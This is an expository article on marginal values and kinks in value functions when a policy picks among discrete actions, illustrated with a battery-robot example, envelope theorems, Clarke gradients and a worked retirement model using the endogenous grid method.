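# Undefined and set-valued marginal values in greedy and discrete-action policies

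## What is a marginal value when a policy picks one action from a list?

A marginal value is the change in a total from one small extra unit of something it depends on. Economists apply the idea to one more worker or one more tonne of coal. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, it applies to a little more battery charge, time or budget. If the total varies smoothly, the marginal value is a derivative, the slope of a curve at a point. But many controllers always take the highest-scoring action from a finite list, so their behaviour stays the same over a range of conditions and then switches. At the switch, the slope may not exist, or may be different on the left and right.

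### States, actions and action values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a rule for the numerical reward at each step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that reduces the weight of later rewards. The state must include everything about the past that is relevant to the future. For example, a moving robot's state must include its speed as well as its position if both matter.

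A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Its value V(x) is the expected total discounted reward for an agent that starts in state x and follows the policy throughout. The action value Q(x, a) is the same total with the first action fixed at a, after which the policy takes over:

Q(x, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | first state x, first action a]

An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. There may be several optimal policies, but as Farahmand points out, they all have the same value function. So the best value in a state is a single number even when several actions are equally best.

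A greedy policy takes the action with the highest action value, called the argmax. When two actions tie for the highest value, the argmax doesn't determine which one to take, so the programmer has to supply a tie-breaking rule, such as "take the first on the list".

### The battery robot

A robot has battery charge m, which can be any nonnegative real number, and must pick one of two jobs. The short job is worth 4 + m and the long job is worth 3m. The episode ends after the job, so these are the action values.

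A greedy robot with m units of charge chooses between a short job worth 4 + m and a long job worth 3m. With one unit, the jobs are worth 5 and 3, so it takes the short one. With three units, they are worth 7 and 9, so it takes the long one. The jobs tie at two units, where both are worth 6.

Below the tie, the robot does the short job, and an extra tenth of a unit of charge adds a tenth to its value, so the marginal value of charge is 1. Above the tie, the marginal value is 3. At the tie, m = 2, the slope is 1 for a decrease in charge and 3 for an increase, so the derivative does not exist there. The next section covers the set of slopes that replaces it.

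The robot's marginal value of charge rises as it gets more charge, which is a little odd because diminishing returns are more familiar. *Economic Bidding Strategy of Electric Vehicles in Real-Time Electricity Markets* (2025), for example, models vehicles that buy and sell power, and finds that the value of stored energy is concave, meaning each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The robot's value curve is the upper edge of two straight lines, which can only bend upwards. With more charge, a different job becomes worth taking, and that job gains more from each extra unit.

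### Why anyone reads these numbers from a policy

A marginal value is the rate at which a policy should be willing to trade one thing for another. If the robot can gain 0.6 of reward by giving up half a unit of charge, it should accept at m = 1, where that charge is worth 0.5, and refuse at m = 3, where it is worth 1.5. Knowing which job the robot does isn't enough to tell whether it should accept.

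In energy markets, marginal values translate directly into bids. The electric-vehicle model uses the marginal value of stored energy to set the highest price at which charging is still worthwhile and, after adding the cost of battery wear, the lowest price at which discharging is. Outsiders also use marginal values to study bidding. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) estimates a value function for each of a set of grid batteries and uses it to calculate the value of keeping a megawatt-hour in storage, which is an input to its test of bidding behavior.

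With a trained policy there is a further reason: training produced the trade-off, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it down. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) studies a cooling plant that can store cold for later. It defines the marginal value of stored cooling as the future electricity cost that one more retained unit avoids, and then sorts operating rules by the figure each one implies. The optimal policy has a finite figure that varies with the time and the state. A rule the paper calls "greedy" has a figure of zero, as if stored cooling had no future use. (That is a different sense of the word. A greedy policy in the argmax sense can value the future perfectly well, since its action values include later rewards.)

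The shadow price is the marginal value of relaxing a constraint. Atkinson's *Shadow Prices* defines it as the change in the best achievable objective from a small change in the constraint, and identifies it with the Lagrange multiplier, the auxiliary variable that an optimiser attaches to each constraint. In the simplest case, a firm has at most X units to sell at price p. It sells all X, and the shadow price of a unit is p. If the robot's charge is treated as a limit on the energy it may spend, the shadow price of that limit is 1 when m = 1 and 3 when m = 3.

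Builders of AI systems use the same interpretation. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching a graph of facts under budgets for graph size, delay and tokens (the units of text a language model handles). The paper interprets the multiplier on each budget as the accuracy gained per extra unit of that budget, "under standard regularity". This condition matters for discrete choices because the result equates the multiplier with a derivative, which may not exist at a tie.

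### The value available, the value earned and the action taken

A lot of confusion comes from differentiating the wrong function. The best attainable value, the value a particular policy earns, and the action that policy takes are all functions of m with quite different shapes.

The best attainable value is the larger of 4 + m and 3m. It rises with slope 1 until m = 2 and with slope 3 after that. At m = 2 the function is continuous, with value 6, but its left and right slopes differ. Such a point is called a kink. A function has no ordinary derivative at a kink, only one-sided derivatives, which are the slopes found by moving in one direction.

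The best value also changes continuously when the rewards change instead of the charge. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard bound. If no reward changes by more than δ, no optimal action value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the bound is 10δ, which may be large but goes to zero as δ does.

The value earned by a policy that is greedy on imperfect scores, however, can be discontinuous. Suppose the robot scores the short job correctly but overrates the long job by 1, scoring it 3m + 1. The scores now tie at m = 1.5, so the robot changes jobs there, which is too early. It earns 5.5 just below m = 1.5 and 4.5 just above. The value function has a jump, or discontinuity, at that point, so it has no finite slope there.

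| Charge m | Short job, 4 + m | Long job, 3m | Best attainable | Job on true scores | Job on faulty scores | Earned on faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | short | short | 5 |
| 1.4 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | short | short | 5.4 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | short | long | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | either | long | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 | long | long | 9 |

So a little more charge leaves this robot worse off, although charge is never harmful in itself. The slopes on either side of the switch don't show this drop. Between m = 1 and m = 2, the slope is 1 for half a unit and 3 for the other half, which would add up to a gain of 2, but the robot gains only 1 because its earnings drop by 1 when it switches. The earned value has no kink at m = 2, because the faulty robot does the long job on both sides and the slope stays at 3. If the robot had instead underrated the long job by 1,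 it would switch too late, at m = 2.5, and its earnings would jump from 6.5 to 7.5. In both cases the jump is as large as the error in the difference between the scores, because the scores are equal at the switch and any real difference there is error.

An error that adds the same amount to both jobs' scores, such as 100, does not change the robot's behavior. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) points out more generally that a greedy policy's performance depends only on how the approximate values rank the available successor states. It also shows that the policy can be bad even when the approximation is accurate, if the discount factor is close to 1.

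Marginal values obtained by differentiating a neural network can be misleading. *The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2011) uses separate symbols for the output of a smooth function approximator and the value that the greedy policy earns. The approximator always has a gradient because the paper assumes it is smooth, but this doesn't show that the earned value has one. At m = 1.5, the faulty robot's earnings drop abruptly, while its forecast, the higher of its two scores, has a kink but is 5.5 on both sides.

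To differentiate the action, we can code the short job as 0 and the long job as 1. On true scores, the robot chooses 0 below m = 2 and 1 above it. Each side is a flat region, a range of inputs over which the chosen action does not change, so the derivative of the action is zero there. At m = 2, where the choice switches, the action has no derivative. The indifference boundary is the set of states or parameters at which two or more actions tie for best. For the robot, it is the single point m = 2. With a second state variable, such as temperature, it would normally be a curve.

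Xu proves the corresponding fact about rewards. If two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change to the reward function can make the one the policy had not chosen the only best action. Choosing between the tied actions with equal probability doesn't help much, because the probability of one still jumps from 1/2 to 1. He applies this to language models, where the list of actions is the whole vocabulary. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, had already counted these sudden changes of action among the limitations of deriving a policy from estimated values, and chose to represent the policy explicitly.

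### Why a flat action does not mean a worthless resource

When the robot's charge rises from m = 1 to m = 1.1, it still does the short job, so the derivative of its action is zero. Its value rises from 5 to 5.1, so the marginal value of charge is 1. Both can hold because charge can affect value by changing which job the robot does or by changing what the same job is worth, and a zero derivative of the action rules out only the first. The envelope theorem, a standard result in optimisation, states more generally that where the best action is unique, the slope of the best value equals the slope of that action's own value with the action held fixed.

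An analyst reading logs of behaviour can easily mistake a flat region, where small changes in charge don't change the chosen job, for a policy whose choices never depend on charge. If a hundred small changes all lead to the same job, the analyst has learned only that the choice is constant over the range tested.

Some zeros are real, but they are zeros in the slope of the value. *Exact value functions and sensitivities for energy storage by fast Legendre transforms* (2026) has a clean example, about the worth of a bigger store as opposed to a fuller one. Write F(s) for the lowest cost of arriving at a given time with s units stored, and B(s) for the lowest cost from then on. The best plan minimises F + B over levels up to the capacity E. Raising the limit slightly at that one time saves money at the rate

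max{0, −F′(E) − B′(E)}

Extra room in the store saves money only if total cost is still falling when the store is full. If the best plan leaves the store partly empty, the extra room is worth exactly zero, though a free unit of energy might still have value.

### A resource and a reward weight

Rewards often contain weights that the designer chose, and one can differentiate value with respect to those too. Farahmand gives the example of the quadratic cost from control engineering, in which the reward at each step is −(‖X‖² + c‖A‖²). Here X is the distance from a target, A is the size of the control action, and the weight c sets how heavily effort counts. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of the best value with respect to c is minus the expected discounted total of squared effort, so it measures how much effort the policy uses. Finding the value of starting a little closer to the target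 requires differentiating with respect to X instead.

If we multiply the pay for the robot's long job by a weight w, the job is worth 3wm, and w = 1 gives the original pay. At m = 1 the robot does the short job, so raising w slightly above 1 does not change the best value. The marginal value of the weight is therefore 0, while the marginal value of charge is 1. At m = 3 the best value is 9w, so the marginal value of the weight is 9, and the marginal value of charge at w = 1 is still 3.

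Kinks also occur as the weight w varies. With the charge fixed at m = 2, the robot does the short job when w is slightly below 1, and the slope in w is 0. When w is slightly above 1, it does the long job, and the slope is 6. The indifference boundary is now the curve m = 4/(3w − 1) for w above 1/3, so raising w from 1 to 1.1 moves the tie from m = 2 to about 1.74.

Someone can give the robot more charge, which makes it better off by the original standard. Raising w changes the standard. At m = 3, raising w from 1 to 1.1 increases the robot's value from 9 to 9.9, even though it does the same job on the same charge.

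## What replaces the derivative where two actions tie?

At two units of charge, the robot's best attainable value has a slope of 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The same thing can happen with more jobs and more resources, so it helps to write the value in a general form:

V(x) = max over a of Q(x, a)

Here the list of actions is finite and each Q(·, a) is a smooth function of the state x.

### A slope for each direction

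Danskin's theorem, from John Danskin's 1967 monograph on allocating weapons, gives the slope of such a function in any direction d. It is the largest of the slopes that the tied actions have in that direction:

V′(x; d) = max over tied a of ∇Q(x, a) · d

The gradient ∇Q lists the slope of Q with respect to each state variable, and its dot product with d is the rate at which Q changes as the state moves in the direction d.

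When charge increases (d = +1), the short job has slope 1 and the long job has slope 3, so V rises at rate 3. When charge decreases (d = −1), the slopes are −1 and −3. The larger is −1, so V falls by only 1 per unit of charge lost, because the robot can choose the job whose value falls less.

*The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop* (Yu, 2012) proves several versions of the theorem, and the proof for a finite list of actions is short. If an action a ties for best at x, the robot can still take it after a small step, so V(x + td) is at least Q(x + td, a). Since V(x) = Q(x, a), V rises at least as fast as the value of every tied action. The other actions are worse by some positive amount at x, and because all the action values are continuous, they are still worse after a small enough step. V is then the largest of the tied actions' values, so it rises no faster than the fastest-rising of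 them.

Suppose we add a third job worth 5 at every m. At m = 2 it is worth 1 less than the best jobs, so it doesn't affect the slopes there. An analyst who mistook it for one of the best jobs would read off a marginal value of zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same mistake in training neural networks, where an option that is not the best can give a slope of zero and stall training.

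A tie produces a kink in V only when the tied actions have different slopes. If the list contained a second copy of the short job, the two copies would tie at every level of charge, but they would have the same slope, so V would not change.

### From slopes to a set of slopes

With one resource, two one-sided slopes describe a kink completely. With several resources there are infinitely many directions, so a single object that contains all the slopes is more convenient. *Generalized gradients and applications* (Clarke, 1975) introduces such an object, the generalised gradient, which equals the ordinary gradient for smooth functions and the older set of subgradients for convex ones. The paper also extends Danskin's theorem on maxima.

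The definition starts from a cautious kind of directional slope. Instead of measuring the rate of change only from x itself, we measure it from all points y near x and take the largest limiting rate:

V°(x; d) = lim sup, as y → x and t ↓ 0, of [V(y + td) − V(y)] / t

The generalised gradient is the set of vectors s for which s · d is at most the cautious slope V°(x; d) in every direction d. At m = 2 the cautious slope is 3 upwards and −1 downwards, so s ≤ 3 and −s ≤ −1. The second inequality means s ≥ 1, so the set is the interval [1, 3].

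For a maximum of finitely many smooth functions, the generalised gradient is the convex hull of the tied actions' gradients, meaning those gradients and all their weighted averages. Each member of this set is a subgradient. For example, 2 is a subgradient of the robot's value at m = 2, although neither job has a slope of 2.

When the state has two variables, the averages have to be taken over whole gradients rather than one variable at a time. Suppose the robot's state also includes w, the weight on the long job's pay, so that the short job is worth 4 + m and the long job is worth 3wm. At m = 2 and w = 1, the gradients with respect to charge and weight, in that order, are (1, 0) for the short job and (3, 6) for the long job. The generalised gradient is the line segment between them. It contains (2, 3) but not (1, 6), even though 1 is a valid slope for charge and 6 is a valid slope for the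 weight.

The pair (1, 6) would give wrong answers. If w rises slightly and charge falls three times as much, the robot stays on the indifference boundary to first order. Both jobs, and therefore the robot, then lose value at rate 3, but the pair (1, 6) implies a gain at rate 3. The kink appears only when the robot crosses the boundary, because along it the tied jobs change in value at the same rate.

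We also can't tell from the set alone which slope belongs to which direction. If the robot always did the worse job, its value would be the smaller of 4 + m and 3m, with slope 3 below the tie and 1 above it. Clarke's set at m = 2 would still be [1, 3]. We have to know that V is a maximum to read 3 as the value of a gain and 1 as the value of a loss. A maximum of smooth functions is Clarke regular, which means its cautious slopes equal its ordinary one-sided slopes in every direction, but the minimum of 4 + m and 3m is not regular at the tie.

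Even with a maximum, one subgradient is easy to mistake for the gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this mistake in an influential method for training image classifiers. The method alters each input, within limits, to make the classifier's loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the classifier to reduce that largest loss. A corollary in the paper states that a step against the gradient at any one worst alteration reduces the largest loss, provided that gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which such a step increases the largest loss, whatever the step size.

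When two losses tie, a step against the gradient of one can increase the larger of the two. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A step against the first gradient, in the direction (−1, 0), reduces the first loss at rate 1 but raises the second at rate 2, so the maximum rises. The direction (−1, −3) would have reduced both. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a step along the first gradient raises the maximum. If the maximum were differentiable, the opposite step would therefore lower it, but this can fail at a tie.

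### Why a gain is worth at least as much as a loss

For one resource, Danskin's formula gives the right slope of V at a tie as the largest of the tied actions' slopes and the left slope as the smallest. So the slope can jump up but never down. The robot can choose the job that loses least when it has less charge and the job that gains most when it has more, so a small amount of charge gained is worth at least as much as the same amount lost.

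Diminishing returns within each job don't change this. Clausen and Strub (2013), in *A General and Intuitive Envelope Theorem*, describe a worker who decides, given his savings, whether to work or relax. Suppose that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last, and that effort doesn't affect this. More savings then matter less and less while he keeps working. At the point where he would just as soon relax, he gives up his wage, has less to consume, and values an extra unit of savings more. The marginal value of savings falls, jumps up at the switch, and then falls again. (Clausen and Strub call this a "downward kink", because the corner of the graph points down. The slope goes up.)

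The upward jump depends on each action's value being smooth. If one action's value has a corner where its slope drops, V can have the same corner. Budget limits can also make V's slope drop, which matters for the later discussion of shadow prices.

Any single price for charge chosen from the set gets some trades wrong. Suppose an analyst quotes 2, the midpoint. At m = 2, gaining a tenth of a unit is worth 0.3 and losing a tenth lowers the value by 0.1, but at the quoted price both changes come to 0.2. If someone offered the robot 0.15 for a tenth of a unit, it should accept, but it would refuse if it used the quoted price. Quoting 1 would fix that decision, but the robot would then refuse to buy charge at 2 per unit, even though extra charge is worth 3 per unit.

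At m = 2, the robot would pay up to 3 for a unit of charge and sell one for anything over 1, unlike an ordinary dealer, whose buying price is below its selling price. At a market price of 2, the robot gains by either buying or selling, so it should not stay where it is. No price makes m = 2 the best stopping point, because the price would have to be at least 3 to rule out buying and at most 1 to rule out selling. This agrees with Clausen and Strub's general result that someone who freely chooses how much of a continuous resource to hold, at a smooth cost, never finds it optimal to stop at a kink of this kind.

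The robot also benefits from uncertainty here. At m = 2 it has a value of 6. If a fair coin toss adds or removes one unit of charge, the value becomes 9 or 5, which averages 7. A calculation using any single marginal value would miss this gain, because the predicted effects of adding and removing a unit cancel out. Clausen and Strub point out that a decision maker whose value function is not concave is locally risk-loving in this sense and can do better with a suitable lottery.

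A subgradient does still carry some information. For every s between 1 and 3, and every change h that leaves the charge nonnegative,

V(2 + h) ≥ 6 + sh

so a quoted price from the set may understate what the robot will have after the change, but it never overstates it. This holds for changes of any size because V is convex (it is the maximum of two straight lines). With curved action values the bound holds only to first order. Two prices, 3 for a gain and 1 for a loss, give the exact answer.

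### The envelope theorem without a smooth choice

Textbooks usually derive the envelope theorem by differentiating the best action. A change in the resource affects value both directly and through the action, and at an optimum the second effect is zero to first order. This derivation doesn't work for the robot because its action switches from short to long with nothing in between. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, objected that many choices come in whole numbers, such as how many projects to run or how many children to have.

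Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removed the requirement altogether. Their theorem needs no notion of one action being close to another, so the list may be finite, infinite or without any order. Its first part says that for any action a that is optimal at m,

left derivative of V ≤ slope of Q(·, a) at m ≤ right derivative of V

whenever these slopes exist. At m = 2 the short job's slope is 1 and the long job's is 3, and both lie between 1 and 3. Where V is differentiable, the outer two are equal and the usual envelope formula follows.

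*Envelope Theorem* (Oyama, 2025) proves the differentiable case in a few lines. For a fixed action a that is optimal at m, the difference Q(·, a) − V is never positive, because V is the maximum, and it is zero at m, so it peaks there. If both functions are differentiable, the slope of the difference is zero at the peak, so their slopes are equal. If V has only one-sided slopes, the same peak implies that the slope of Q(·, a) at m is at least V's left slope and at most its right slope. The proof does not depend on how the best action changes.

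V must therefore have a kink wherever two optimal actions have different slopes, whether the list of actions is finite or infinite. With an infinite list, V can fail to be differentiable even without such a tie. Oyama refers to an example in which the best choice is always unique and changes continuously, but the value function still isn't differentiable everywhere. This can't happen with a finite list of smooth actions.

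The second part of the theorem recovers the value from the slopes. Write a(s) for any optimal action at charge s. Then

V(m₁) = V(m₀) + ∫ from m₀ to m₁ of (slope of Q(·, a(s)) at s) ds

Milgrom and Segal assume that each Q(·, a) is the integral of its slope (absolute continuity), that the slopes exist everywhere, and that a single integrable function bounds them all. They also assume that a best action exists at almost every s. A finite list of smooth action values on a bounded interval meets these conditions.

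As the robot's charge m rises from 1 to 3, the slope of V is 1 until m = 2 and 3 after that. Integrating the slope gives 4, which matches V's rise from 5 to 9. The result is the same whichever job the robot does at m = 2, and whether we use 1, 2 or 3 as the slope there, because a single point has no width and adds nothing to the integral.

V cannot jump at that point, because between two levels of charge it changes no more than the action value that changes most. The integral formula therefore still holds despite the kink, though it would fail at a jump. The earnings of the robot with faulty scores can jump because they are not a maximum, and adding up their slopes misses the drop at m = 1.5.

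A policy can satisfy the formula without being optimal. *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (Sinander, 2022) shows that a policy satisfies the formula if and only if its value is absolutely continuous and it meets a local condition: over any range of the parameter, replacing each action by the one meant for a slightly different parameter value has no first-order effect on the total payoff. In one of the paper's examples, both the best and the worst possible policies satisfy the formula. So does a robot that always does the short job. It earns 4 + m, which has slope 1 everywhere, so the integral gives its earnings exactly, but at m = 3 it earns 7 when it could have earned 9.

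These results extend to several resources. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) gives the first part for a vector of parameters, assuming the value function has a gradient. The integral also works along any smooth path between two states if the same conditions hold there.

### Do kinks matter if they have measure zero?

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, moving a distance r changes its value by at most Lr. If every action value has this property with the same L, so does their maximum. For the robot, L is 3. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no length on a line (the robot's single kink), no area in a plane (a boundary curve), and so on in higher dimensions.

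Lauzier (2021), in *Envelope theorem and discontinuous optimisation*, uses Rademacher's theorem to show that kinks remain rare even when the payoff jumps. In his example, a person starts at a point x between 0 and 2 and may move to another point. A final position y gives a payoff of y if y is at least 1 and nothing otherwise, and moving costs α per unit of distance. If α = 2, a person who starts below x = 0.5 stays put, and the value is 0. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, the person moves to 1, and the value rises with slope 2. Above 1, the person stays put, and the slope is 1. The value function is continuous even though the payoff jumps at 1, and its only kinks are at 0.5 and 1.

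At x = 0.5 the slope rises from 0 to 2, as the theory for smooth actions predicts. At x = 1 it falls from 2 to 1, which is consistent with the earlier result because the options here are not smooth. Moving to 1 carries a penalty of 2|x − 1|, so the value of that option itself has a corner at its peak, x = 1.

Kinks can be ignored for some purposes if they have measure zero. If the robot's charge comes from a distribution with a density, such as a uniform draw between 0 and 4, the probability that it equals exactly 2, where the kink is, is zero. The average marginal value over these uniform draws is therefore well defined. It equals 2, because half the draws give 1 and half give 3. The integral formula also relies on kinks having measure zero.

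But the reply holds only if the state has zero probability of landing on the boundary. Measure zero, which refers to length or area, doesn't guarantee that, because something often makes the state more likely to land on the boundary than elsewhere.

People create ties on purpose. Suppose the robot has three units of charge and its owner wants it to do the short job, which is worth 7, instead of the long job, which is worth 9. The owner must add a bonus of at least 2. To spend as little as possible, the owner pays exactly 2 and relies on the tie-breaking rule to select the short job. This makes the robot indifferent at m = 3. The same kind of tie arises whenever one party pays another just enough to accept.

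Symmetry creates unintended ties. Oyama gives a problem whose best choice is −1 when a parameter q is negative and +1 when it is positive, with value (2/3)|q|. At q = 0, which most people would take as their baseline, the two choices are mirror images and tie. The set of slopes at this point is [−2/3, 2/3], so an analyst who picks the midpoint reports a marginal value of zero, even though changing q in either direction increases the value at rate 2/3. The same problem arises for a robot halfway between two identical charging stations.

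Coarse state grids are a more ordinary case. If the controller records charge in whole units from 0 to 4, the tie at m = 2 is one of five states and has a probability of 20 percent when the states are weighted equally. Rademacher's theorem does not apply to five isolated points. Strictly, a function on such a grid has no derivative, only differences between neighbouring states, and at m = 2 these are 1 on one side and 3 on the other.

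Some processes push the state towards the boundary. Suppose the robot gains 0.3 units of charge between episodes after doing the short job and loses 0.3 after doing the long one. Starting from m = 1, it goes to 1.3, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2, then alternates between 1.9 and 2.2. Smaller steps would keep it closer to the tie. It never has exactly two units, but from either level a change of 0.3 towards the tie crosses it, and neither of the marginal values, 1 and 3, gives the correct value for that change.

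Optimisation can also lead to a kink, depending on its direction. Minimising a maximum tends to end at one. Training against worst-case inputs, for example, lowers the largest loss until another loss is equally large, and then has to account for both. Maximising V minus a smooth cost instead moves away from any kink where the slope of V increases, as Clausen and Strub's result implies.

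## How does a later discrete choice change earlier marginal values?

The battery robot does one job and stops, so the kink at two units of charge affects no earlier decision. If the robot first had to decide how much charge to use on another task, the charge it kept would determine which job it did next, and the kink would affect that first decision. An example from economics is a person who decides in each period how much to spend and whether to retire. *The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models* (Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) solves this problem exactly, so we can follow a kink backwards through time and measure it at each step.

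### The retirement model

Life lasts T periods. In each period a worker with wealth M chooses how much to consume, c, which can be any amount up to M, and whether to work or retire for good. Her payoff in that period is

log(c) − δd

where d is 1 if she works and 0 if she has retired, and δ is the disutility of work. She discounts later payoffs by β per period. Unspent wealth grows by a factor R, and the wage y arrives at the end of a period of work, so next period's wealth is R(M − c) + yd. She cannot borrow.

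The paper's main illustration sets T = 20, R = 1 (no interest), β = 0.98, δ = 1 and y = 20. In period T a wage would arrive too late to spend, so everyone retires and consumes all they have. The last real choice between working and retiring is therefore in period T − 1.

If the worker retires in T − 1, she has M to spread over two periods. She consumes M/1.98 now, and her value is 1.98 log(M) plus a constant. If she works, she has M + 20 to spread, consumes (M + 20)/1.98 now, and gets 1.98 log(M + 20) − 1 plus the same constant. (This holds for wealth above 20.41. With less, she would like to borrow against her wage, so she consumes everything she has.) The two are equal when

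1.98 log((M + 20)/M) = 1, which gives M = 20/(e^(1/1.98) − 1) ≈ 30.44

She works if her wealth is below 30.44 and retires if it is above. The two choices tie at 30.44, so the best value has the slope of working just below that point, 1.98/50.44 or about 0.039, and the slope of retiring just above it, 1.98/30.44 or about 0.065. The marginal value of wealth therefore jumps by about two thirds there. Iskhakov and colleagues call this a primary kink.

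Each slope also equals 1/c, the marginal utility of consumption. At the threshold, consumption falls from 25.5 to 15.4 because a worker who retires gives up her wage.

### How the kink spreads to earlier periods

In period T − 2, a worker who stays in work consumes c and reaches T − 1 with wealth M − c + 20. Write V for the best attainable value in T − 1. She maximises

log(c) − 1 + 0.98 V(M − c + 20)

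She will retire in T − 1 if she arrives with more than 30.44, which means consuming less than M − 10.44 now. The objective has a kink where consumption equals M − 10.44, and for a range of wealth levels it has a peak on either side of the kink. If she plans to work again in T − 1, she has M + 40 to spread over three periods and consumes (M + 40)/2.9404, where 2.9404 is 1 + β + β². If she plans to retire then, she consumes (M + 20)/2.9404.

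With M = 28, these amounts are 23.1 and 16.3, and the kink lies between them at 17.6. Working again is the better plan at this wealth. As wealth rises, the plan to retire catches up, and the two are equal when

2.9404 log((M + 40)/(M + 20)) = 0.98, which gives M ≈ 30.56

The 0.98 is the discounted disutility of working in T − 1. At M = 30.56 her consumption drops from 24.0 to 17.2, and the wealth she takes into T − 1 jumps from 26.6 to 33.4, crossing the threshold of 30.44.

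If she consumed 20.12, she would land exactly on the threshold. Consuming slightly more would then add 1/20.12, or about 0.050, per unit and reduce the discounted value of next period's wealth by only 0.98 × 0.039, or 0.038. Consuming slightly less would also be an improvement, because each unit saved would add 0.98 × 0.065, or 0.064, which is more than the 0.050 lost. So landing on the kink is worse than landing a little to either side of it. The robot was in the same position with two units of charge and a market price of 2, because it gained by either buying or selling.

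The jump in consumption raises the marginal value of wealth in T − 2 from 0.042 to 0.058 at M = 30.56, or by about 40 percent. This is a secondary kink. The worker keeps working in T − 2 on both sides of it, so looking only for a switch between work and retirement in that period would miss it.

The formula for slopes at a tie assumes that each action's value is smooth, but the value of working in T − 2 itself has a kink. We can still use the formula by listing whole plans instead of single actions. With no interest, and enough wealth that the ban on borrowing doesn't matter, a worker who plans n more periods of work has M + 20n to spread over the rest of her life. Each retirement date gives one smooth curve, the best value is the highest of these curves, and every kink is a tie between two retirement dates. The table gives the ties in the last three periods in which the worker has a real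 choice.

| Period | Wealth at the tie | Retirement dates that tie | Consumption below → above | Marginal value below → above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − 1 | 30.4 | T and T − 1 | 25.5 → 15.4 | 0.039 → 0.065 |
| T − 2 | 30.6 | T and T − 1 | 24.0 → 17.2 | 0.042 → 0.058 |
| T − 2 | 49.4 | T − 1 and T − 2 | 23.6 → 16.8 | 0.042 → 0.060 |
| T − 3 | 31.2 | T and T − 1 | 23.5 → 18.4 | 0.043 → 0.054 |
| T − 3 | 49.6 | T − 1 and T − 2 | 23.1 → 17.9 | 0.043 → 0.056 |
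| T − 3 | 68.1 | T − 2 and T − 3 | 22.7 → 17.5 | 0.044 → 0.057 |

*Supplement to “The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models”* (Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2017) proves the general result that the value function in period t has one primary kink and T − t − 1 secondary ones. In the first of 20 periods there are therefore 19 kinks, although the worker makes only one irreversible yes-or-no decision. The proof requires βR to be at most 1 and the disutility of work to be less than (1 + β) log(1 + β), which is about 1.35 here.

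Iskhakov and colleagues also count T − t kinks due to present and future borrowing limits. Consumption changes slope at these kinks but does not jump, so the marginal value of wealth, 1/c, does not jump either.

These jumps need not appear in any one worker's consumption over time. When the interest rate exactly offsets discounting (Rβ = 1), the workers that Iskhakov and colleagues simulate consume the same amount in every period, even though their consumption rules have many jumps. A jump is a difference in consumption between two workers with slightly different wealth in the same period, and each worker has only one level of wealth in that period.

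Random income softens the secondary kinks. A worker who doesn't know exactly what she will earn can't place herself just to one side of a threshold, so her expected value averages over both sides. The primary kink remains, because she still chooses between working and retiring today. (Random shocks to her taste for work can remove that one as well, as a later section explains.)

### What a grid does to the kinks

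The usual way to solve such a model is value iteration. A program calculates the value at a list of wealth levels, joins the results with straight lines, and uses the resulting function to solve the period before. Iskhakov and colleagues tried this with 2,000 equally spaced wealth levels up to 600 and, at each one, 10,000 possible levels of consumption. The consumption rule they computed still had substantial errors and missed many of the jumps. They concede that their version was crude and that better-placed grid points might help, but a standard implementation would work the same way.

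Those wealth levels are about 0.3 apart. Suppose two neighbouring levels are 30.3 and 30.6, on either side of the kink in T − 1. The line between them has a slope of about 0.053. This matches neither a worker's marginal value of wealth nor a retiree's, but it looks reasonable because it lies inside the generalised gradient at the kink, [0.039, 0.065]. The line also runs above the true value at the kink, so having wealth near the threshold looks better than it is. The program passes this error on to T − 2 and every earlier period.

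The endogenous grid method, which Christopher Carroll introduced in 2006, starts from a level of savings and works back to wealth. It uses the first-order condition (a little more consumption now must be worth as much as the future consumption it displaces) to find current consumption, then adds savings and consumption to get wealth. For T − 2, savings of 10 give a wealth of 35.76 and savings of 11 give a wealth of 26.98. The two savings levels can't both be optimal at those wealths, because a worker's optimal savings never fall as her wealth rises.

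The first-order condition holds at both peaks of the objective, but only one peak is the best choice. At M = 28, the marginal value of wealth is 1/23.1, or 0.043, at the correct solution and 1/16.3, or 0.061, at the wrong one. Iskhakov and colleagues compare the values of the competing solutions and discard the worse ones, which in this example are the points with savings from 7 to 13. With 2,000 grid points, their method matches the exact solution except for relative errors of around one in ten thousand, which come from future borrowing limits. Dobrescu and Shanker (2024), in *A fast upper envelope scan method for discrete-continuous dynamic programming*, and Bueren have since proposed other ways to discard the false solutions. Bueren uses this same retirement model as a test.

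A grid can create jumps as well as hide them. To average over random income, a program often replaces the continuous distribution with a few values. Iskhakov and colleagues show that using ten equally likely incomes produces spurious jumps in consumption. Each income reaches the threshold at a different level of savings, so the average has several small kinks that a continuous distribution would smooth out.

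### Why an optimal choice avoids the kinks

The worker in T − 2 jumped over the kink in T − 1, as Clausen and Strub's result about stopping at kinks requires. The theorem behind that result is more general. Under fairly weak conditions, the value function is differentiable at any state that an agent reaches by an optimal choice, even if the function has many kinks elsewhere.

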